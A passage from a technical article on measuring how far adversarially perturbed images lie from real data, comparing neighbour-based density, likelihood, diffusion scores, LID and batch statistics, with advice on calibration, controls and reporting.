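Suppose that 10,000 real points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, with k = 5. Let ρ be the query's distance from the centre and c the cosine of the angle between the query and a real point, both seen from the centre. The squared distance between them is

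$$1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho c$$

A real point and its fifth-nearest neighbour typically have a cosine of about 0.117, which gives the ball around that point a squared radius of 2 − 2 × 0.117, or about 1.77. Setting the query's squared distance from the point equal to this squared radius gives the smallest cosine at which the ball still contains the query.

| Distance of query from the centre | Smallest cosine needed | Share of balls that contain the query | Density | Distance to nearest real point |
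|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.072 | 2.1% | about 42 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 | 0.117 | 0.05% | 1 | 1.31 |
| 1.05 | 0.160 | 0.0003% | just under 0.01 | 1.35 |

The first and last queries are both 0.05 from the sphere, but their densities differ by a factor of several thousand. A query at the centre is 1 away from every real point and inside every ball, so it has the highest possible density, 2,000, even though no point inside the sphere is further from the data. The distance to the nearest real point has a milder form of the same bias, since it is shorter for the query inside the sphere than for the one on it.

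Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, state the general result for precision, the share of queries that lie in at least one ball. The real points come from a continuous distribution on a sphere in d dimensions, and their number N must grow more slowly than exponentially:

$$\frac{N}{a^d} \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty, \text{ for every } a > 1$$

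In the first proposition, queries come from any continuous distribution on the solid ball inside the sphere, and precision tends to 1 with arbitrarily high probability as d grows. In the second, queries fill the space between the sphere and a larger ball around it, and precision tends to 0.

The published proofs mistakenly treat half of a sphere as a vanishingly small cap. Their conclusions still hold for a fixed k if the queries are a fixed fraction of the radius inside or outside the sphere, as in the table. The conclusions are less certain for queries spread evenly through the solid ball, because nearly all of those queries lie extremely close to its surface when d is large.

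The sampling condition matters because enough real points would shrink the balls until they stayed close to the sphere. The number of points needed grows exponentially with d, so collecting more data is rarely a practical remedy. In tests by Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, larger samples reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made no visible difference above 64.

Density exaggerates the asymmetry because, unlike precision, it can exceed 1. Räisä and colleagues observed a score of around 200 in their sphere test, which used 1,000 real points in up to 128 dimensions. That is the maximum for k = 5, and it means every query was in every ball. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed found that coverage is also affected. It approaches 1 for queries inside the sphere and vanishes for queries outside it.

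### Why low intrinsic dimension weakens the effect

The MNIST manifold has far fewer than 784 dimensions. In fewer dimensions, 10,000 points cover a sphere more densely, so the balls are smaller and follow its surface more closely. The table shows the same calculation for spheres whose intrinsic dimensions match a low and a high estimate for MNIST.

| Intrinsic dimension of the sphere | Radius of a typical ball | Density at 0.95 | Density at 1.05 |
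|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 152 | 1.21 | about 5 | about 0.2 |
| 783 | 1.33 | about 42 | just under 0.01 |

At 15 dimensions, the asymmetry is mild for a small step but still present. As the query moves further inward, density rises to about 3 at a distance of 0.67 from the centre, then falls to 0 at the centre. A query that moves steadily away from the data can therefore produce a curve that rises and then falls, much like the MNIST curve.

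A 15-dimensional sphere occupies 16 of the 784 dimensions of MNIST's pixel space, and the other 768 lead neither inward nor outward. If a query leaves the sphere along one of those 768, its squared distance to every real point grows by the same amount, and after a step of 0.5 its density is about 0.02. Density works as intended for most such perturbations but fails for those with a large enough component toward the inside of a curved manifold or the middle of a cluster.

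Hubness is more strongly correlated with intrinsic dimension than with the number of input values. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness of the neighbour counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of input values. They also shuffled the values of each input separately across the dataset, which destroys the relations between inputs and raises the intrinsic dimension. This raised the skewness from 1.0 to 3.1 for the 2,000 digits with 240 pixel values.

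### Symmetric precision and recall

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed's remedy uses balls around the queries as well as around the real samples. Each query's ball reaches to its k-th nearest fellow query. Complement precision is the share of queries whose own ball contains at least one real sample. It has the opposite bias from ordinary precision, since it vanishes for queries inside the sphere and saturates for those outside. Symmetric precision is the smaller of the two:

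$$\text{symmetric precision} = \min(\text{precision},\ \text{complement precision})$$

Symmetric recall is likewise the smaller of coverage and recall. Recall is the share of real samples that lie in at least one query's ball. On the concentric spheres, both symmetric measures stay low on either side.

They are less dependable elsewhere. In tests by Räisä and colleagues, they were the only measures to pass every requirement of the sphere test, but symmetric precision failed 9 of the 14 checks of whether a measure responds correctly to basic differences between distributions, and density failed 6. Salvy and colleagues also found a failure with spheres. They drew the real samples from two spheres of different radii in a 60/40 mixture, and the generated samples from a mixture with the radii and proportions swapped. The two sets were disjoint, yet symmetric precision and recall rose above zero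 in high dimensions because both kinds of ball were misleading at once.

Symmetric precision also needs a batch of queries, so it can't score a single attacked image, and its value depends on which other images are in the batch.

### Contrast loss as an explanation for the MNIST curve

Clipping suggests a specific way for density to rise on MNIST without any movement toward the manifold. In a clipped black-and-white digit, black pixels can only brighten and white ones only darken, so every pixel that moves gets closer to another real digit's value where the two images differ, and further from it where they agree. If M pixels move and the images differ at M_d of them, the squared distance changes by

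$$\varepsilon^2 M - 2\varepsilon M_d$$

The attacked image therefore ends up closer to the other digit as long as M_d/M is more than ε/2. This can happen even if the attack isn't aimed at that digit. If clipping leaves a random half of the pixels free to move, the two digits differ at about the same share of those pixels as in the whole image. The table gives the ε at which the distance, after first falling, returns to its starting value.

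| Pixels at which two digits differ | Distance between them | ε at which the distance is back to its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6.0 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 0.16 |
| 106, a typical pair | 10.3 | 0.27 |

The same calculation applies to the average of all MNIST digits, which is a blurred grey shape. A typical digit starts about 7.3 from this average. A clipped random-sign perturbation with ε = 0.13 reduces that distance to about 6.8, but it also moves the digit 2.6 from its starting point, mostly off the manifold. The digit is now more central because it has lost contrast, and it is no more like a real digit than before.

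This makes contrast loss a plausible hypothesis for the rise in density. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed showed that the effect can occur with real images, without any attack. They changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity portraits and measured precision in the embedding space of an image classifier. Images at 40% of their normal contrast scored higher than images with normal contrast, even though they were obviously less realistic.

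There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The distance to a digit originally 6 away rises above 6 at ε = 0.09, so clipped random signs would soon push images out of small balls. Only the large balls around isolated digits would keep gaining images at higher ε, and it's unclear whether they could keep density above its clean value until ε = 0.38. The weak correlation with the overall mean in the other digit dataset also suggests that the average of all digits isn't a strong hub. Contrast loss can't explain the rise on PathMNIST, because a large clipped step pushes the colour values of tissue photographs toward the extremes and increases contrast.

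One could decide between the two accounts by measuring each attacked image's distance from the manifold at every ε, along with its density and its distance from the average image. If attacked images enter the balls because they lie close to real ones, as Venkatesh and Steinbach argue, their distance from the manifold should stay small or shrink as density rises. If contrast loss is responsible, that distance should grow while the distance from the average image shrinks. The test needs a dataset with a known manifold, such as FONTS, because even the distance to the nearest real sample can shrink as an input leaves the data, as the sphere example shows.

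An easier control would use MNIST itself, replacing the attack's signs with random ones, clipping the result in the same way, and recomputing density. If the curve rises just as much, the rise does not depend on the classifier's gradient.

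## Other measures of distance from real data

Density counts real samples instead of measuring how far away they are, so it can rise as an image moves away from the data. A measure that tracks distance from the manifold should rise with ε as the attack moves the image further off it. It should also rise for random noise, which takes an image nearly as far off the manifold as an attack does. A score that rises only for attacked images may detect attacks well, but it doesn't measure distance from real data.

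### What a projection leaves out

Principal component analysis (PCA) models the data as a flat space through the average image μ, along the K directions in which real images vary most. If those directions are the columns of a matrix V, the residual of an input x′ is the length of the part outside that space:

$$\text{residual} = \lVert (x'-\mu) - VV^{\top}(x'-\mu) \rVert_2$$

Local PCA fits the flat space only to the real images nearest the input, so it suits a curved manifold better. An autoencoder replaces the flat space with the set of images its decoder can produce, and the residual is the distance between the input and its reconstruction.

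None of these models fits real images exactly, so a clean image already has some residual r₀. A random sign step is nearly perpendicular to that leftover part, so for PCA the squared lengths add:

$$\text{residual}(\varepsilon) \approx \sqrt{r_0^2 + \varepsilon^2 (n-K)}$$

The residual rises slowly until the step is about as long as r₀, and after that roughly in proportion to ε. An attack can therefore go unnoticed when the model fits poorly. If r₀ is 7.9, the average reconstruction gap that Shamir and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 autoencoder, the same calculation shows that the usual step of 1.74 raises the residual only to 8.1. Without the clean version for comparison, nobody could tell that increase from the ordinary differences between photographs.

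Fading an image x toward the data mean μ lowers its PCA residual. If x′ = μ + a(x − μ), with a between 0 and 1, the residual of x′ is a times that of x. At a = 0, the image is the mean and its residual is zero, even though the mean of all MNIST digits is a grey blur. Density has a similar bias toward the centre of the data.

An autoencoder's residual can overstate or understate an image's distance from real data. It overstates the distance to the nearest image the decoder can produce if the encoder gives a poor code. But a flexible autoencoder may accurately reconstruct images that look nothing like its training data, and one that copies its input has a residual of zero for every image.

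### Likelihood

A generative model can instead estimate how probable an image is. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. This network predicts each colour value from the values before it, and the product of those predictions is the probability of the whole image. To judge a new image, they count how many of the N training images are no more probable than it is. If that count is T, the p-value is

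$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

If 499 of 50,000 training images are no more probable than the new one, p is 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

At ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, every attack tested lowered the images' PixelCNN likelihood, and so did random noise. The noise left a standard network's accuracy at 87%, while FGSM cut it to 15%. PixelCNN likelihood therefore falls when an image departs from the data, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. The noise also moved the images less than FGSM did, about 1.1 instead of 1.7, because it drew each pixel's change uniformly from −8 to 8.

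A simple model shows how likelihood should depend on ε. If the data are normally distributed with standard deviations σ₁, …, σₙ along their principal directions, a random sign step lowers the log-likelihood on average by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

The drop grows with the square of ε, and most of it comes from directions that lead off the manifold, along which real images hardly vary.

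Likelihood is a misleading measure of distance from real data when a change makes an image more probable. Song and colleagues note that changes that lower the probability are far easier to detect with PixelCNN than changes that raise it. For a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, the centre has a log-likelihood about 50 higher than a typical sample, so it gets a p-value of 1 even though samples almost never fall there. A two-sided test, which also flags unusually high likelihoods, would catch this case.

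Song's group also used the PixelCNN to repair attacked images by changing their pixels to nearby, more probable values. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced this defence's accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the claimed 46% to 9%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares the defence to MagNet, an earlier one that used separate models for detection and repair.

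### Diffusion scores

In learning to remove noise, diffusion models estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability after blurring the data with noise of standard deviation σ. Near a flat manifold, the log-probability falls off as the squared distance divided by 2σ², so the length of the score is about

$$\lVert \text{score} \rVert \approx \frac{\text{distance from the manifold}}{\sigma^2}$$

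For a step straight off the manifold, the score's length should rise in proportion to ε. It also depends heavily on σ. A distance of 1.74 gives a score of length 174 at σ = 0.1 and only 7 at σ = 0.5.

*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) reports that attacked images usually had scores with larger norms than clean ones, except when the attack also targeted the score network. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that the score at a single noise level is too sensitive to that level to separate clean and attacked images completely.

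Few studies have varied ε. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) did so for world models, which predict future video frames so that a machine can plan its actions. It scored the predicted frames by how large a correction the model's own denoiser would make to them. The AUC, the probability that a random attacked example scores higher than a random clean one, was 89% at ε = 0.1 and 100% at ε = 0.2 and 0.4. Simple statistics such as the largest value had an AUC near 50%, which is no better than guessing. The increase with ε is consistent with larger perturbations moving inputs farther from real data, but the score applies to the model's predictions, not to the attacked inputs.

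*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a popular detector of generated images that adds noise to an image, lets a diffusion model remove it, and measures the difference between the result and the original, called the diffusion error. Real photographs typically have larger errors than generated images, because generated images fit the model better. Using this error to measure distance from real data would therefore rank generated images as closer than real ones, so a small error does not show that an image is real.

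A detector can also work without measuring distance. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) passed images through a diffusion model and back, then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the results for attacked images from those for clean ones. The classifier's success shows that the two groups differ, but it doesn't measure how far either group is from real data.

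### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the neighbour-based dimension estimate to a single input. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) take the distances r₁, …, rₖ from the input to its k nearest clean samples and divide k by the sum of ln(rₖ/rᵢ).

Ma et al. (2018) expect local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to rise under attack because an attacked input can move in all n dimensions of the input space, while the data around it occupy far fewer. The estimate also rises for a simpler reason, which is that leaving the data makes the distances to an input's neighbours more nearly equal. Suppose an input on a line has four neighbours on that line at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the input moves 4 units straight off the line, the distances become about 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7, and the estimate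 rises even though the input moved in only one new direction.

| Distance off the line | Distances to the four neighbours | LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.2, 3.6, 4.2, 5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.8 | 26 |

The data are still one-dimensional, but the distances are now more similar, which raises the LID estimate. Far from the line, the estimate grows with the square of the distance to the line. LID also behaves well at the centre of a sphere, where density is highest, because all the distances are equal there and LID is therefore infinite.

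Ma's group gives an example of two points with the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average neighbour distance and the same kernel density (a smoothed count of nearby samples). Their local intrinsic dimensionalities (LIDs) are 1.5 and 4.4. But LID depends only on ratios of distances, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged.

LID also responds weakly when the reference samples are sparse. Ma and colleagues used random batches of 100 clean images, with k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the neighbours treated as local made up a fifth of the batch. Suppose an MNIST digit's neighbours are at distances of 8 to 9. A step of 2.0 straight off the manifold increases those distances to about 8.2 to 9.2, which raises LID by only about 6%.

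The LID detector computes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer of the classifier, rather than relying on pixel distances alone, and combines the results with logistic regression. For the one-step gradient attack, its AUC was 96.9% on MNIST, 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN, compared with 78.1%, 64.9% and 70.4% for kernel density. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses LID as a baseline, including for detecting FGSM attacks.

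Ma's group trained the detector to treat noisy images as normal, using noise as large as the attack's perturbations. At the CIFAR-10 network's last layer, noisy and clean images had nearly the same local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), while a stronger attack raised it. LID separated attacked images from the others only in the network's late, fully connected layers. Noisy images are also off the pixel manifold, so the detector's success must come from how the attack changes the network's internal response.

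### LID and stronger attacks

If LID tracked distance from the data, stronger attacks would be easier to detect. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, one iterated attack was easier to detect when it was stronger. Detection AUC was 82.5% when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and 99.8% when it continued for 50 steps.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the reverse for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that puts a wrong class ahead by a chosen margin κ, called the confidence. The table gives results for detectors trained on the same attack at the same κ.

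| Confidence κ | MNIST AUC | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 examples detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 82.9% | 43.3% |
| 40 | 81.9% | 82.9% | 40.4% |

A larger confidence margin usually requires a larger perturbation, but confidence and ε are different quantities. The decline is probably because a confident adversarial example lies among real images of the wrong class in the late layers, so its neighbour distances look normal again. The 50-step attack may instead have pushed the network's response beyond anything real images produce. Training on all five confidence levels at once did not help, with CIFAR-10 AUC between 82% and 84%.

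Lu and colleagues also tested the LID detector on examples made using a different network. The CIFAR-10 results are hard to interpret because most of the images did not fool the target network. But on MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 40 reduced the target's accuracy to 5%, and the detector caught only 36% of the images.

High LID makes neighbour measures fragile in general. Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval*, calculates how far a data point must move toward a query to improve its neighbour rank from kₓ to kₜ. As a share of its original distance, this is typically about

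$$1 - \left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\mathrm{LID}}$$

Moving from 100th to 10th nearest neighbour takes about 37% of the distance when local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 5, but only 7% when it is 30. Furon found that LID often exceeded 30 for network features of CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, so small changes can reorder the neighbours.

### Comparing whole batches

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of inputs. It uses a kernel, a similarity score such as exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. For real samples X and queries Y,

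$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(x,x') + \text{mean } k(y,y') - 2\,\text{mean } k(x,y)$$

If the two sets come from the same distribution, pairs with one member from each set are on average as similar as pairs within either set, so the result is close to zero. The constant γ sets the distance scale. If γ is too large, nearly all the similarities are close to 0, and if it is too small, they are all close to 1.

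Fréchet distance compares only averages and covariances. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is usually written as

$$\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Computed on pixels, the Fréchet distance would respond sensibly to random noise. If the data occupy a flat d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional pixel space, a random sign step of size ε adds ε² for each of the n − d directions off the subspace and very little for the others. The total is about ε²(n − d), the squared distance off the manifold. In practice, researchers compute the Fréchet distance on the features of an image classifier and call the result the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Garcia and colleagues chose FID because they doubted that pixel distances capture how similar two images look.

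Both measures rise when a whole batch fades toward the average image, so they don't share density's bias toward the centre. But matching averages and covariances does not make the individual inputs realistic. Suppose the real values are −1 and +1 in equal numbers, and the queries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Fréchet distance between them is zero, even though the queries are most common around 0, where there are no real values. MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect the difference, given enough samples.

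Neither measure can judge a single input. Song and colleagues note that an earlier MMD test needed many suspicious inputs, whereas their likelihood test needs only one. Mixing clean and attacked images in a batch weakens the signal further. If a tenth of the queries are attacked, the difference between the two distributions is a tenth of what it would be if all were attacked, and MMD², being a square, falls to a hundredth. The change in density would fall only to a tenth.

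### Distance inside a network

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how attacks change the internal representations of 48 small MNIST networks. Each network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and ten outputs. Three networks had ordinary training, and the other 45 trained on attacked images, with three random seeds for each combination of three attacks and five budgets.

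All three attacks take one step. The first is FGSM, the second scales the gradient to a fixed length, and the third scales it so that its largest entry equals ε. Apart from clipping, the second and third attacks move an image in the same direction and differ only in how far they move it.

For each network, the researchers took the 64-unit layer's response to 1,000 clean test images and their attacked versions, and placed both in a shared three-dimensional map. They then computed three measures. Normalised displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and attacked positions, divided by the median distance between two clean images. Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among their ten nearest clean neighbours. The third measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

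The networks trained against the largest-entry attack looked best when each network faced its own training attack. But averaged over all three attacks, they had the largest normalised displacement of the defended networks at the three largest budgets (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233). Their neighbour recovery was also the lowest, at 0.77, 0.55 and 0.30. The undefended networks had at least as much displacement as any defended network in all 45 comparisons.

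Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank defences in opposite ways. The results at the largest budget suggest a simpler explanation.

| Attack used in training | Its typical displacement in pixels | Accuracy lost to that attack | Accuracy lost to FGSM | Normalised displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.856 | 0.414 |
| FGSM | 2.63 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.206 |
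| Gradient scaled to a fixed length | 1.50 | 0.398 | 0.412 | about 0.25 |
| Gradient scaled by its largest entry | 0.64 | 0.173 | 0.721 | 0.300 |

The largest-entry attack moves an image only a quarter as far as FGSM at the same nominal ε, so it is both a weak attack to train on and an easy one to test against. Accuracy and displacement rank the networks in the same order when all of them are tested with FGSM. The two rankings disagree in this table because the networks were tested with attacks of different sizes.

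The undefended networks show the same problem at ε = 8/255. They lost 0.232 of their accuracy to FGSM and only 0.055 to the largest-entry attack, but FGSM moved the images 0.67 and the largest-entry attack moved them 0.16. At ε = 32/255, the largest-entry attack moved the images 0.64 and the networks lost 0.380 of their accuracy. The largest-entry attack, which follows the gradient, therefore did more damage than FGSM, which follows only the gradient's signs, at nearly equal displacement, as expected for a nearly linear network.

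These measurements can also be used to check the effect of clipping. If clipping cancels half of the pixel changes, FGSM at ε = 8/255 should move an MNIST digit by 0.62. The measured value, 0.67, is close, and the total pixel change implies that about 58% of the pixels changed.

The MMD results are easy to misread because the clean and attacked sets contain the same images. With the kernel that Ismalej and colleagues used, two independent sets of 1,000 images from one distribution would have an MMD² of about 0.0012. For the undefended networks, FGSM at ε = 4/255 produced an MMD² of only 0.0007 (p = 0.92) in the original 64-unit layer, although it cut their accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. A high p-value here means that the sets are more alike than independent samples would be, so it doesn't show that the attack had no effect.

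The choice of space matters just as much. For the undefended networks under FGSM at ε = 16/255, neighbour recovery was 0.87 in the 64-unit layer and 0.25 in the three-dimensional map. Compressing 64 dimensions into three probably crowds the images together, so a small movement takes an image past more of its neighbours.

Other internal measures don't always change steadily with ε. In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020) measured how quickly the variance of a layer's activity falls from one principal direction to the next. They applied perturbations with ε from 0.1 to 4.0 directly to each layer's input. Accuracy and this rate rose and fell together under random noise, but their relationship had a peak under the sign attack, so the attack's strength can't be inferred from the rate alone.

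### When pixels and features disagree

Distance inside a network can be zero even when an image has moved far in pixel space. In the MNIST networks that Ismalej's group trained, the first layer computes 128 weighted sums of 784 pixels, so at least 656 independent directions leave all the sums unchanged. Moving an image any distance along these directions, within the valid pixel range, has no effect on later layers. Normalised displacement stays at 0 and neighbour recovery at 1, even if the image no longer resembles a digit.

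*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) searched for large changes to images that leave the classifier's answer the same. The changed images were about 12 from the originals in straight-line distance, and the classifier still gave the original label every time. When the search also reduced the distance between the images' features and those of clean images, a detector based on feature distance caught none of them.

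The opposite happens in ordinary attacks, which look for small pixel changes with a large effect on the network. The feature distance can then be large even though the image has moved only slightly off the pixel manifold, so neither distance can replace the other.

### Embeddings of vision-language models

*GeoDetect* measures distance in the embeddings of vision-language models. Clean embeddings vary strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. In tests with a version of CLIP, the embeddings of attacked images had more of their squared length in the directions where clean embeddings vary least. They also had larger residuals after projection onto the top ten principal components of the clean embeddings.

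The method computes one of four scores for an embedding: average distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), kernel density, or Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding is from the clean average, after dividing the distance along each principal direction by the standard deviation of clean embeddings in that direction. A small move therefore counts heavily in a direction where clean embeddings vary little. The table gives AUC on ImageNet for CLIP and for ALBEF, which also combines its image and text embeddings into one.

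| Score | CLIP, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the image embedding | ALBEF, attack on the fused embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 99.7% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| LID | 99.3% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6% | 99.9% | 81.4% |
| Kernel density | 98.7% | 96.8% | 66.8% |

Detection is nearly perfect when the attack targets the same embedding that the score uses. When the attack targets the fused embedding instead, with the same pixel budget, neighbour distance is little better than guessing. Most of the scores use only the image embedding, which this attack does not directly target. LID also uses the fused embedding and the model's inner layers.

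Neighbour distance did worse than guessing for TCL, another model with a fused embedding. Its AUC was 33% and 34% on two collections of captioned photographs, so in about two-thirds of random pairs the attacked image was closer to its clean neighbours than the clean image was to its own.

*GeoDetect* includes a theorem that predicts the opposite. According to the theorem, if clean embeddings lie within some distance α of their manifold and attacked ones lie more than 3α from it, then an attacked embedding is, on average, further from a random clean embedding than a clean one is. Being far from the manifold doesn't guarantee this by itself. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional sphere is closer to a random point on the sphere than a second random point usually is.

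The image attacks in these tests all used ε = 8/255, so the AUC figures don't show whether the scores rise steadily with ε. An attack with half that ε might be much harder to detect, and one with twice that ε might not be easier, given LID's results on more confident attacks.

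## How to build and report a measure

A neighbour count can rise even as an input moves away from the data, so a curve of scores against ε is hard to interpret by itself. Readers also need to know how the measure responds to clean images and to changes that are not attacks. Choices made beforehand, such as sample sizes, can also change the result.

### Choosing the space

In pixel space, two images are near each other if their brightness values almost match. So a weak attack leaves an image near its original, but shifting a thin digit sideways by one pixel moves it far away. Naeem and colleagues cite such shifts as a reason to use embeddings instead. In an embedding, two images are near each other if a particular network responds to them similarly.

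Pixel space suits measuring how far a perturbation moves an image off the data manifold, because ε and displacement are also in pixel units. An embedding is better for judging whether an image still resembles real ones. The embedding should come from a network other than the one under attack, because the attack works by changing what that network computes. A write-up should name the network, the layer and the preprocessing.

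"Near" also needs a threshold. One option is to measure the distance from each held-out clean image to its closest reference image, and to call an input near if its distance is below the 95th percentile of those values. One in twenty held-out clean images then doesn't count as near the data, which shows readers how strict the threshold is.

Vashist and colleagues propose replacing ball counts with the average of these nearest-neighbour distances, which they call Chamfer distance. They distorted 5,000 photographs by adding noise to their latent codes. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, density fell only from 1.21 to 1.18 and coverage from 1.00 to 0.99, while the average distance rose from 31.4 to 35.0.

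The distance is clearly more sensitive here, but the test made it unusually easy for distorted photographs to keep their ball-count scores. The reference set contained the original of every distorted photograph, so a copy could score well by staying in the ball around its own original. Anyone measuring attacks should keep the originals out of the reference set, as Venkatesh and Steinbach did.

### Calibrating on clean data

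An average distance can't be interpreted without a clean value to compare it with. When Vashist and colleagues used real ImageNet photographs as queries, the average distance to the nearest reference photograph was 10.6, not zero. Every other measure needs a clean value too, so the first run should always use held-out clean images, with the same number of reference samples N, number of queries M and k as the attack runs.

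Coverage depends on the number of reference samples, the number of queries and k. Naeem and colleagues recommend 10,000 reference samples, 10,000 queries and k = 5, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969. With only 1,000 queries, the expected coverage drops to 0.38, and it would take k = 32 to bring it back above 0.95. A larger k widens every ball, so queries farther from a reference sample count as near it.

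Symmetric precision also changes with sample size. In another test by Vashist and colleagues, it fell from 0.50 to 0.17 as the query set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images, even though every query was a real photograph.

The expected density of clean data is 1 at any sample size, but density can still change with sample size when the two distributions differ. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, show that density approximates the ratio of the query distribution's probability density q to that of the real data p, averaged over the real samples. In that average, p cancels:

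$$\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx = \int q(x)\,dx = 1$$

As the number of samples and k grow, density therefore approaches 1 even if p and q differ. The cancellation fails where real data never occur, so queries strictly off the manifold would lower the limit below 1.

Density varies from run to run, so one clean run is not enough. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a large bias and a large spread for density at 10,000 samples or fewer, even when both sets came from the same normal distribution. The expected value in that case is exactly 1, so the apparent bias suggests that the average over runs had not yet converged. Repeating the clean run on many random splits gives a range of scores, and an attacked batch is unusual only if its score falls outside that range.

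### Plotting against budget and displacement

Researchers should record each image's displacement after clipping and plot the results against both ε and displacement. The first plot shows results by how far the attacker was allowed to move the images, while the second shows them by how far the images moved and allows comparisons across datasets and attacks, and between an attack and random noise. Researchers should also report the clipping limits, the pixel scale, and the share of images that did not move because their gradient rounded to zero.

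The tested budgets should be most closely spaced in the range of realistic attacks. Venkatesh and Steinbach's smallest attack, at ε = 0.05, was about 13/255, larger than the customary 8/255. Their curves don't show what happens below ε = 0.05.

### Reporting single inputs

The average density of a batch can stay the same even when individual images change a great deal. If half of the images gain 0.5 in density and the other half lose 0.5, the average does not change. Each attacked image has a clean original, so the most informative plot is a histogram of the per-image change in density at each ε.

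*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) makes a similar case for image generators. It scores each point from 0 to 2, with scores near 0 where generated samples are unrealistic and near 2 where the generator misses real data. A histogram of the scores shows both failures.

The shaded bands in Venkatesh and Steinbach's plots show quartiles across batches of 100 images. They describe how much batch averages vary, so they can't replace a measure of how much single images vary. For ball counts, it also helps to list how many queries the fullest balls contain, because a few crowded balls can produce a high density.

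### Controls

Each of the following controls goes through the same measure as the attacked images, with the same reference set.

| Control | How to make it | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sign noise | Random signs, clipped like the attack and scaled to the same displacement | The score changed because of the classifier's gradient |
| Borrowed perturbation | The attack's sign pattern for a different image | The score changed because the perturbation was fitted to this image |
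| Contrast-matched clean image | The clean image with the brightness and contrast of its attacked version | The image moved toward real data, when it only lost contrast |
| Natural changes | Small shifts, rotations and lighting changes, or photographs from another source | An unusual score means that the image is unrealistic or under attack |

A measure may still be good if random noise and the attack give the same curve, because noise moves an image almost as far off the manifold. Matching curves only mean that the score carries no information about the classifier. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) used this kind of control in an experiment on human perception, comparing the FGSM and PGD directions with eight other patterns of +1 and −1 on the same three photographs.

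Random signs lack the spatial texture of a real attack, so the borrowed perturbation is also necessary. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used a similar control, turning each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which kept its statistics nearly identical. Flipping removes most of an attack's effect. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), perturbations made for a single image reduced a network's performance to between 5% and 10%, but flipped versions reduced it only to between 70% and 75%.

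Clipping complicates the borrowed control. A pattern clipped on one digit is zero wherever clipping blocked the change, and the blocked pixels are different in the next digit. It is better to borrow the signs before clipping, clip them on the new image, and then match the displacement.

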